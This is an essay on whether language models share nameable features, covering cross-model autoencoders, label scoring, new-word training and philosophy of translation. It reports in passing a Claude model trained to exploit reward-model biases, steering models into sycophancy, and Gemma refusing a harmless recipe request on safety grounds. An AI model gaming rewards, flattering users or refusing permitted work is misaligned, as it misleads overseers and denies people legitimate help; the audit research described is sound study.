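A shared dictionary saves labelling work only if a label written once fits every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this with FADE, a 2025 framework that gives each label four scores. Clarity measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous. Responsiveness measures whether the latent is active when the labelled concept is present, and purity measures whether that activity is specific to the concept. Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in the way the label suggests. A latent labelled "tennis" that responded to every text about tennis, but also to texts about cricket, would score high on responsiveness and low on purity.

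The researchers sampled 100 latents, had a language model label each one, and scored every label in all four models. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs reached the clarity threshold of 0.9. The dedicated dictionaries did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so the low rate came from unclear automatic labels and not from sharing a dictionary.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
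| Clear labels, in the models where they were clear | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| Labels clear in at least one model, scored in all four | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 |
| Correlation of scores between models, all labels | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.371 |

The labels that were clear in one model transferred well, with average clarity falling only from 0.98 to 0.85. The 0.85 average includes the models where the labels had already passed, so clarity in the other models must be somewhat lower on average. The result is also based on very few labels, because only about 17% of the sampled latents had a label that was clear in any model.

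The high correlations in the bottom row show that labels tend to succeed or fail in all the models together, but they don't show that most labels succeed. One latent got the label "should" and another "prepositions and articles". A precise label like "should" will probably score well in every model and a vague one badly in every model, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

In another test, the researchers labelled 90 latents four times each, using only one model's passages at a time, and compared the labels afterwards. In 88 cases, all four labels described the same concept. This is strong evidence for those 90, but they came from a pool selected mainly for wide use and high correlations between models, so the test doesn't show how often the labels would agree for an ordinary latent.

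### Attaching a new model to an existing list

A common vocabulary would have limited use if researchers had to retrain it for every new model. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze SharedSAE and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. During this training, the original models selected the latents half of the time and the new model selected them the other half. To test the method, the researchers left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. On average, the attached model reached 97.9% of the explained variance of its dedicated autoencoder. Each attachment took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method worked about as well for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different design, and for a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

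A universal adapter translates activations from different models into a common space before a dictionary is trained on them. *One Adapter Pair per Model* describes a space of 3,072 numbers, with an adapter for each model that converts its activations into the space and back. Training brings activations for the same text close together in this space and pushes those for different texts apart. The researchers trained the space on four models, then trained one ordinary autoencoder on it without identifying which model each activation came from. They added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapter.

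When any two of the original models processed the same text, their sets of 32 active latents had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59 to 0.61. A score of 0.6 means that the two sets shared 24 latents out of 40 distinct ones, while random sets would score about 0.001. Pairs that included OLMo scored 0.60 to 0.61, although the autoencoder's training data did not include OLMo's activations. For one latent, the texts that activated it most in OLMo mentioned an Egyptian, while those in two other models mentioned a Pakistani and something Swedish, so the latent apparently stood for nationalities in general.

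By the same measure, two models in SharedSAE score about 0.44, since they share 78 of 128 latents on average. The adapter's figure may be higher partly because it counts only the 32 strongest latents. It also comes from models the researchers had screened for compatibility. They tested whether a linear map could convert each candidate's activations into those of a Llama model well enough to pick the matching text out of 4,096. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. One vocabulary may therefore work very well for some groups of models and be almost unusable for others, at least with simple linear adapters.

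A concept atlas starts with an already labelled dictionary. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 in *Atlas-Alignment*. They ran the same half a million passages through Gemma and a new model, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of records. With this rotation, someone can look up "chess" in the atlas and find the corresponding neurons in the new model. In three versions of Llama, the best matches for chess were neurons that responded to lists of moves or to chess software.

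Puri and colleagues estimate that this reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred. But recording only the highest activation in a passage discards its position. A neuron for chess moves and a neuron for the names of chess players would look much the same, because both are active in reports of chess games. The top match for dreams in one Llama model responded to a passage about falling asleep on a plane, a related but different subject.

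An atlas is also fixed in advance, so it may have no entry for what a neuron detects. A rotation still gives that neuron a description of the same overall strength as any other, but the description might be spread weakly across many concepts.

Ognev's group compared these ways of attaching a model by using each to add Gemma to a shared dictionary they had trained without it. Their own method recovered 98% of the explained variance of Gemma's dedicated autoencoder. Training only a decoder, as Wu and Che did for an atlas in 2026, recovered 80%, and a linear map like the one in Atlas-Alignment recovered 69%.

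### Whether training forces the agreement

All of these methods penalize disagreement, so any agreement found afterwards may reflect the training more than the models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly promotes agreement on two of the things they measure, which latents the models select and how strongly. Their training clearly produces a good part of the agreement. When they removed the cross-reconstruction term in an early version, the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and for a typical latent, the number of its 50 strongest positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10.

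In the same experiment, the agreement between models had little effect on each model's own reconstruction, which went from 94.5% to 94.3% of the dedicated level when the term was removed. This is some evidence that the shared latents describe the individual models well, since forcing the models to use a bad description would probably have made reconstruction worse. But the differences between seeds suggest that every model has many good dictionaries. Joint training could then pick ones that happen to agree, even if they describe none of the models better than other dictionaries would.

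Ognev's group reply that they measure agreement with each model selecting latents by itself, so the selection rule can't make the latents coincide during the test. They also point to the models that were attached after the dictionary was frozen and so couldn't influence its contents. These models had a median correlation of 0.785, the same as models trained together from the start. The agreement also held up fairly well on Wikipedia, which SharedSAE hadn't been trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72.

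Neither reply removes the effect of training. An encoder tested alone was still trained to agree with the others. An attached model can't change the dictionary, but its encoder and decoder learn from the latents that the original models select. In the adapter study, OLMo's adapter was likewise trained to imitate the average of the other four models, so although the autoencoder wasn't trained on OLMo, the method as a whole was.

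Better evidence comes from the linear map that Ognev and colleagues included as a competitor. They fitted it to convert Gemma's activations into Qwen's, then used Qwen's existing encoder to select the latents. This procedure did not train Gemma to activate particular latents, yet the median correlation with the remaining models was 0.72. Gemma's activations must already have contained the information needed to use the shared list, in a form that a simple map could extract.

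That does not show whether Gemma uses those latents as units. A linear map can extract many quantities from an activation with more than a thousand numbers, including some that the model never uses. Attaching a network with random weights would be a useful control, because untrained language models can also have similar activations. If a random network could use the shared latents nearly as well, the agreement would be weak evidence about what models learn.

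Repeating the joint training from new seeds would help too. Ognev's group did this three times and found that explained variance changed by at most 0.003, but similar reconstruction doesn't mean that each run learned the same latents. If the entries changed from run to run, the shared list would be a convention that all the models can use rather than a discovery about them, though it would still save labelling work.

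SharedSAE's results come from models of about a billion parameters, at a layer roughly 85% of the way through, on text from English educational web pages. The choice of layer matters somewhat, since an early version reconstructed one model from another better at half depth (0.65 against 0.60). The adapter study used a layer at half depth and attached models with up to 14.8 billion parameters, but only compatible ones. Other languages are almost untested, with only hints such as a latent for praise that responded to both English and French examples. The shared list also has some of the usual faults of a large dictionary, including feature splitting, with two latents for the word "United".

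### Whether a shared latent does the same thing in each model

Shared latents, like matched latents from different seeds, don't always affect the output in the same way. Ognev and colleagues gave labelled latents one score for how they relate to the input text and another for how they affect the output. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. A correlation of 0.5 means that the score in one model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other model's score. FADE's faithfulness scores had a lower correlation of 0.37.

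Steering gave a more encouraging result for some kinds of latent. The researchers steered all four models with twelve shared latents and had language models judge whether the resulting text showed the labelled concept. At twice a latent's usual strong activation, the share of texts showing the concept rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, though the text became less coherent. Random latents had almost no effect. A latent for layers of rock worked in every model, but latents for the names of months worked in none, which suggests that a latent that detects a word doesn't necessarily make a model produce it.

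The same latent also tended to make similar words more likely in different models. The median overlap between two models' 30 most strongly promoted words was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This understates the similarity because translations don't count as overlap. For example, the rock latent promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that shared latents could also transfer a more complicated behaviour between models. They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding the combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

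The adapter study shows how much the rest of the network contributes to a model's output. Researchers took activations from the middle of one model, translated them, and passed them through the upper layers of another model to predict the next word. The prediction matched the second model's own choice in 72% to 88% of cases. When the prompt was a question about which AI model was speaking, Llama's activations passed through Qwen's upper layers produced the answer "I am Qwen". A shared vocabulary could therefore have one entry describing what activates a latent in every model, but it might need a separate note on the latent's effects in each.

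## Whether human words can name the features

Even a feature that every model shared might have no name. People coined words such as "tennis" for their own purposes, and a network trained to predict text may group things in ways that nobody has needed to talk about. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that understanding AI will therefore require new words.

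### The case for new words

Hewitt and his co-authors start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Some belong only to people and some only to machines, and even those that seem to be shared probably differ in detail. Their example of a machine concept comes from the game of Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised top players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win the game. They suggest that AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern in the position that people still don't understand.

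Naming a feature with a familiar word can hide how it differs from the human concept. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt's group would give it a new name as a reminder that what it detects probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

A new word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody would use it twice. "Thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. The concept also has to be close enough to what people already understand for them to learn it.

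Hewitt and colleagues assume that models' concepts differ from ours, without measuring the difference. In Mahner and colleagues' vision models, the most widely shared dimensions were also the easiest to describe, so the difference may matter least for a shared vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack, in reply to the argument that better models will come to share our concepts.

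They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, since they can always be combined into longer descriptions. They concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to build on. Someone who had to describe a house every time would never arrive at "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it makes their claim weaker than their title suggests. On this argument, existing words can describe a machine's concepts, though often inconveniently.

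Another of their arguments counts against the idea of a complete list. They hold that there are infinitely many concepts to understand about language models, and that a complete map of features wouldn't explain a model any more than the wiring diagram of a worm's entire nervous system has explained the worm. But a vocabulary doesn't need an entry for every concept. English has a finite number of words, and people combine them to describe things no dictionary lists.

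### Training a model to use a new word

Hewitt's group also showed how to add a word to a language model. A model starts processing each token from its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers add a token w that has never appeared in any text, give it an embedding E_w, and train only that embedding. Each training example has a prompt x containing the new word, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training looks for

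min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L is low when the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". They trained the word on responses that did and didn't obey the instructions. On instructions held back from training, the ordinary version of Google's Gemma never produced a response of the required length. With the new word, many more responses were the right length.

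The second experiment taught Gemma a word for giving varied answers. Gemma then had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find it within n guesses with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time. With the word, its guesses varied much more and it found the number far more often.

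These experiments show that a model can learn a new word for a human concept such as length or variety, but English already had words for these. The researchers tried to name one of the machine's own concepts only in the third experiment. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, citing safety. It often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word apparently worked even with "not", although the training hadn't combined the two.

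The experiment shows that Gemma tends to score refusals badly. That is easy to say in ordinary English, so the experiment doesn't provide an example of a machine concept that needed a new word.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extended the method by asking models to explain their new words. A one-word synonym could convey only part of the meaning, so the researchers used questionnaires that included requests such as planning an answer of the new kind. They trained one new word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of the unrelated word "single". The model's replies described the word as calling for incorrect answers. Not every question produced a useful reply, so another model summarized all the replies. New words also worked better than examples in the prompt for making a response meet several requirements at once.

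An embedding has meaning only in the model it was trained for, so researchers can't just copy a new word's embedding from Gemma to Llama. They could, however, train the same word in each model using the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Those pairs would serve as the word's shared definition, which each model would store in its own embedding.

### Chess concepts without names

The best evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

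The study suggests that people can learn a concept before it has a name. But four players are too few to show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, and these four were unusually well prepared to learn them. An ordinary player might have seen nothing in the same positions. Success is also easier to check in chess, where a strong program can evaluate whether a player's moves have improved, than in a language model, where most features have no comparable test.

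Researchers could still adapt the approach to latents by showing people texts that activate a latent, without any label, and asking them to pick out new texts that would activate it. If people succeeded but couldn't say how, the latent would be a good candidate for a new word. If they failed after plenty of examples, it might stand for a concept people can't learn, or for nothing in particular. The vision raters found no pattern in most of the model-specific dimensions, but nobody had tried to teach them the dimensions first, so it's unclear which of these cases applies.

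### Labels that fit the wrong thing

Many latents already have labels, but some of the labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues compared the automatic labels in a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with what activated the latents. The dictionaries have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

| Label | What activated the latent |
|---|---|
| references to coffee | the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
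| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | the word "exposure", including in photography |
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| climate change and its impacts | about 97% of all tokens |

The latent labelled "references to coffee" also affected what Llama wrote about coffins. Given the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, Llama normally continued with the word "coffin". When Ronge's group turned the latent down, Llama used related words such as "casket" instead.

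They argue that cases like this undermine the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. These latents may not be human concepts, but that doesn't show that words can't name them. "The letters 'coff'" is a clear description in English. The program that wrote the label was probably given many passages about coffee and few or none about coffins, and a test on a small sample could easily have missed the mistake for the same reason. Of the five latents in the table, only the one labelled as climate change has no obvious better description.

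Labels that distinguish similar latents are harder to find. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that particularly fitted each label, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for cafés. The intended latent was the most active of the five for only two of the sets. The labels therefore suggested differences that the latents mostly didn't have, though the latents may have differed in other ways.

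Conversely, three latents in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when the researchers steered Llama with them. Merging dictionaries by comparing their labels would have combined these three and kept the five in layer 18 apart.

These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often labels are wrong. Ronge's group also found labels that worked well. One coffee latent in layer 18 was active on words for coffee and espresso in English, German and Japanese, and another latent matched its label about regret and sadness.

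Even an accurate label may not describe anything the network has learned. Joshi and colleagues observed that labels can score well on random structure. This can happen because a network with random weights still starts from the same numbers every time it processes the word "tennis". A dictionary could therefore contain a latent for that word, and the label "the word 'tennis'" would correctly predict when it was active, even though the pattern came from the text and not from anything the network had learned. Comparing the network with a random copy, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2, can help to reveal this.

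### Describing activations in sentences

A label can only name what the dictionary has already separated. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without the dictionary. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

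‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. As Anthropic explains, they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The verbalizer produced nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text behind each activation. This explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use, then raised the figure to 60% to 80%.

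The two copies could have developed a private code, since training didn't reward readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente's group tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that words can name 60% to 80% of a model's features. The reconstructor consists of the early and middle layers of the same model. If a description resembles the original text closely enough, running it through those layers may produce a similar activation even if it doesn't identify the features involved. The researchers found that descriptions sometimes quoted the text. They argue that quoting can't fully explain the result, because they limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and the texts were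 often longer.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions got general themes right more often than details, and claims that appeared again in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

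Sentences did have an advantage when the researchers investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden flaw. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases", and AI agents using the verbalizer could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data.

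However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned about the biases. It may have read the idea from the activation, or it may have detected signs of chocolate and inferred the rest from what it had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things an activation doesn't contain, which a simple linear method such as a sparse autoencoder is less able to do.

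An informal test suggests that one verbalizer might serve several models. An independent researcher took 45 latents from a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B, used a linear map to convert their directions into Gemma 3 27B's activation space, and had Gemma's verbalizer describe them. The researcher then compared each description with those that Qwen's own verbalizer gave of the same latent and of the other 44. On a scale where identical texts score 1, similarity averaged 0.16 higher for the same latent than for the others. The difference was 0.21 when the researcher mixed each direction with an average Gemma activation. The descriptions often kept the general subject, but the details could change, as when Gemma's verbalizer described a latent for preparing food as one for preparing mushrooms.

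### What a model is ready to say

A verbalizer learns to put activations into words, but some parts of an activation already make the model more likely to output particular words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) used these parts to separate the part of an activation that the model can readily report from the rest. The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

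Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They measure how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, at that position in the text and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table J of average effects. Multiplying J by the table W that the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for tokens gives

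V = WJ

Each row of V is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output a certain token, now or later. Averaging favours directions that can lead to a word such as "spider" in many contexts over those that do so in only one sentence.

To find out how much of a concept these directions capture, the researchers asked the model about the concept and recorded the activation just before it answered. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, then approximated what was left as a sum of 16 word directions. This sum contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, the model thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers tried to replace its choice with another from the same category by changing only part of the activation. Changing the part made of word directions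 put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest.

The same small part also contributed to reasoning that the model didn't write down. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was among its strongest word directions, although the word wasn't in the prompt or the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6.

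The word directions explained at most about 10% of the variance in whole activations, and about 25 were typically active at once. Few sparse autoencoder latents aligned with a word direction. The rest mostly handled syntax and other routine processing.

People may still be able to name the other 90%, because the experiments measured which words the model was ready to output, and people may have words for things that a model can't report. For example, the model could continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, which requires some record of how long the current line is. While it did so, no numbers appeared among its strongest word directions, and changing those directions didn't move the line breaks. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and changing their directions changed its answer from 46 to 65. "The length of the current line" is a good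 human name for the information in both cases, although only the second involved the model's own words for it.

The low figure is also compatible with the verbalizer's 60% to 80%, because the Jacobian lens has to add up a few fixed directions, one per token, while the reconstructor can use a whole description and much of the model's own processing. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token, although the researchers describe extensions for these, and its results are almost unreadable in the first third of the layers.

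The lens is useful for a shared vocabulary because its entries come with names. If two models both have a token for "spider", each would have a direction for it, and researchers could compare what the two directions do. However, the list would be limited to the models' tokens, so it would leave out concepts that no single token names.

### Filing a description

The case for sentences is stronger on the question of what can be described. Sentences can distinguish coffee from the letters "coff", and they can express an idea for which a dictionary has no latent. Hewitt's group accept this, and their experiments didn't find a machine concept that ordinary English couldn't describe.

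But a collection of descriptions isn't a vocabulary. The verbalizer describes a whole activation, which may involve dozens of features, and it samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time. If one description mentions "a formal account of a court" and another "royal officials in a historical chronicle", someone has to decide whether they refer to one feature or two. Until then, nobody can count how many models have the feature or look up what others have found about it. The compute required is also a problem, since each description takes about 500 tokens.

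The reconstructor might help with the decision, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't use it for this. It could turn both descriptions into activations, and researchers could measure how similar the activations were. Paraphrasing a description made little difference to its reconstruction, so two wordings of the same idea should usually produce similar activations. Researchers would still have to choose a similarity threshold, as they do when they match latents.

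Each entry in a vocabulary could also have a fixed identifier, like those in Medical Subject Headings, or a new word of the kind Hewitt's group proposes. The entry would include a description in sentences and examples of texts that do and don't activate the feature. Researchers could then correct a description from "references to coffee" to "the letters 'coff'" without losing track of earlier work on that latent. The example texts would matter most for features that people can recognize but can't yet describe, like the grandmasters' chess concepts.

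## When two vocabularies can be translated or merged

Suppose two research groups have each compiled a vocabulary of features, with a description and example texts for every entry. To combine the two vocabularies, someone has to decide which entries mean the same thing and what to do with the rest. Philosophers have long argued about whether two human vocabularies can always be translated into each other, and whether more than one translation can be correct. Applying their arguments to the features of neural networks goes beyond what they claimed.

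### Rival translations of "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of people no outsider had ever met. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record when people agree, starting with a guess about which words mean yes and no. Listening isn't enough, because if the language also had sentences for "Animal" and "White", someone who saw a white rabbit would volunteer only one of the three, and the linguist wouldn't learn that the other two were also true.

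Quine accepted that this could show people say yes to "Gavagai?" in the situations where English speakers would say yes to "Rabbit?". But it leaves open what the word refers to, which could be whole rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, or parts still attached to a rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at one also points at the others.

A rabbit lasts longer than a rabbit stage, so a linguist could try to find out which one "gavagai" means by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the linguist first has to translate "the same". An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, shows how the rival translation can survive this test. One linguist translates the question as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and another as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and both expect the same answer in every situation.

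Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that disagreed with one another and still fitted everything the speakers were disposed to say. This thesis, called the indeterminacy of translation, covers all the evidence that behaviour could ever provide, not just the limited evidence linguists have.

Some philosophers doubt that the alternatives fit equally well. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) mentions counterexamples from Evans and Fodor and others' attempts to repair the argument. One difficulty is that words combine. If "gavagai" meant an attached rabbit part, people should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they don't, a defender of this translation can retranslate "white" as "belonging to a white animal", but may then have to adjust the translation of every other sentence about white things. A translation manual with many such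 repairs is implausible, although it may still fit the behaviour.

Most wrong labels for latents are a simpler problem. The labels "references to coffee" and "the letters 'coff'" fit different texts, and testing the latent on the word "coffin" is enough to decide between them. Quine discussed a similar case with an American coin that has an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A beginner may believe that "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" apply to the same coins, yet apply only "Indian nickel" to a forgery with the head but no buffalo. Two labels could likewise fit a latent equally well on ten million tokens of ordinary text but differ on a sentence written to separate them.

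A closer parallel to "gavagai" would be a latent that was active on every token of any text about tennis and nowhere else. The labels "tennis" and "part of a text about tennis" would get the same detection score on any set of texts. Few users would care which was right, because they could use either to predict when the latent would be active. Quine likewise thought that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" could match as whole sentences even if nothing settled whether they matched as terms. Matching as whole sentences is enough for a vocabulary that only describes when latents are active, but a vocabulary that is also meant to list the concepts a network has needs its labels to match as terms.

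### What interventions can settle

Researchers can read every number in a network, change some of them and see what happens to the output, whereas Quine's linguist could only present situations and record the answers. Such experiments can distinguish between labels that fit the same inputs. For example, a direction for "spider" might represent the subject of a text, or it might only prepare the model to write the word. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the model's answer about how many legs the animal has, which would be surprising if the directions only prepared it to write the animals' names.

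Some rival descriptions fit every intervention, though. In an invented network, an activation has two numbers, t and j. Later layers give words about rackets a score of 2t and words about hospitals a score of 3j. One vocabulary has entries for tennis, with strength t, and injury, with strength j. Another has "sports news", with strength s = t + j, and "play rather than injury", with strength d = t − j. The scores are then

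racket words: 2t = s + d

hospital words: 3j = 1.5(s − d)

Adding 1 to t is the same as adding 1 to both s and d. Both vocabularies can describe every possible change to the activation, and their descriptions always predict the same output. For example, if t = 2 and j = 1, both descriptions give racket words a score of 4 and hospital words a score of 3.

Most people would prefer the first vocabulary because each entry affects only one kind of word. It is also sparser, since a text about tennis alone needs one entry in the first vocabulary and two in the second. These are good reasons, but they concern the simplicity of the description, and no intervention on this network would give another reason to prefer the first vocabulary. A real network may provide better reasons. If a later neuron responded only when t passed a certain threshold, t would have a role in the mechanism that s and d lacked,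 although the second vocabulary could still describe the threshold as one on s + d.

Interventions therefore only narrow the indeterminacy. They rule out labels that make false predictions about the network, but leave a choice between descriptions that make the same predictions. We can often choose the simplest, but Quine saw no reason to expect a single simplest theory and thought that many might tie. Descriptions of a network could tie in this way if it used a plane in which no direction was special. The remaining choice wouldn't matter for a monitor that has to predict when a model will deceive someone.

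### Choosing a vocabulary by its usefulness

Rudolf Carnap thought that some choices of this kind were practical and had no true answer to discover. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) distinguished questions asked within a linguistic framework from questions about the framework as a whole. Someone who has accepted the language of numbers can prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred. But when philosophers disagreed about whether numbers themselves are real, Carnap couldn't think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. He thought the sensible version of their question was whether to use the language of numbers at all. The answer depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple the language is for its purpose, which is a matter of degree.

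Facts can still influence the choice of vocabulary. Carnap observed that experience strongly suggests using three coordinates for space but doesn't force anyone to. If someone confirmed that balls had escaped from sealed boxes at seances, using four coordinates might become advisable. The circle that weekdays form in some models' representations is a comparable reason to allow entries in a feature vocabulary to have more than one dimension.

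On Carnap's view, whether a particular dictionary has a latent for tennis injuries is a question within a framework, which researchers can answer by experiment. Asking whether tennis and injury are the "real" units, rather than sports news and play, would be asking which vocabulary to adopt.

This may be too simple for some theories of features. Peng and colleagues' theory offers a way of describing activations, but it also claims that an exact sparse description exists, which could be false. Quine rejected the sharp line between accepting a language and accepting a claim, and Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that most philosophers now think Carnap's distinction has failed, but he thinks Quine's criticisms leave the distinction's central points untouched. Carnap and Quine nearly agreed on the practical question, and Carnap approvingly quotes Quine's advice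 of "tolerance and an experimental spirit".

### Whether a vocabulary could be wholly untranslatable

Quine's problem is that a vocabulary can have too many translations. Another possibility is that a network's vocabulary has no translation into ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody could have grounds for believing that another group of speakers had such a vocabulary.

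A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which people understand the world. Davidson assumed that people with different schemes would have languages that couldn't be translated into each other. An untranslatable language is usually said to count as a scheme if it fits its speakers' experience, but Davidson thought that fitting all possible experience just meant being true. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language that was largely true but untranslatable. Since Davidson held that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation, we would have no reason to call such a language a scheme.

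Davidson considered a possible way round this. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the differences add up so that English speakers can't translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian, and if they told us so, we might doubt our own translation of what they said.

Partial failures of translation are easier to understand because we can describe them using everything that does translate. In Davidson's example, a friend sees a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, which is a similar kind of sailing boat. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. We usually choose whichever interpretation leaves the friend with more reasonable beliefs, but Davidson thought no general principle could decide between the two. He concluded that we can't make sense of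 people having different conceptual schemes, and so can't say they all share one either.

The same question arises if a latent labelled "tennis" is active on a report of a badminton match. The latent could represent racket sports in general, or the network could have confused the two games. Intervening on the latent might help distinguish these cases. If its activity made the model more likely to mention Wimbledon in the badminton report, that would be some evidence of confusion.

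Davidson's argument against total failure of translation is less convincing for networks. It depends on speakers holding sentences true, whereas a latent doesn't assert anything. Researchers can also have good evidence that a feature matters without being able to translate or name it. Mahner and colleagues showed this by removing model-specific dimensions, most of which people couldn't interpret.

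Davidson also thought interpreters have to assume that speakers are right about most things, a principle called charity. Assuming that every latent means something would be riskier, because labels can score well even on random structure.

### Taxonomies that cut across each other

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that Quine's arguments could support the opposite conclusion. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* claims that there is often no translation, rather than endlessly many. He had found that passages in old scientific texts made no sense until he learned how the writers used certain words. The word translated as "motion" in Aristotle's physics, for example, covers every change with two end points, not only changes of place. A historian can learn the older language, but Kuhn denied that this guarantees being able to translate it.

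Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, traced the problem to words for kinds of things. Two such words can't apply to the same thing unless one kind contains the other. A spaniel is also a dog, but no dog is also a cat. When people find something that breaks this pattern, such as the duck-billed platypus, they have to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a word.

"Planet" is Kuhn's example of a word that changed in this way. According to *Copernican revolution (book)*, the Greeks counted seven planets, including the Sun and the Moon. Copernicus classified the Earth as a planet that travels around the Sun, according to a University of Illinois summary.

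| Body | Planet for Ptolemy | Planet for Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | yes | yes |
| Sun, Moon | yes | no |
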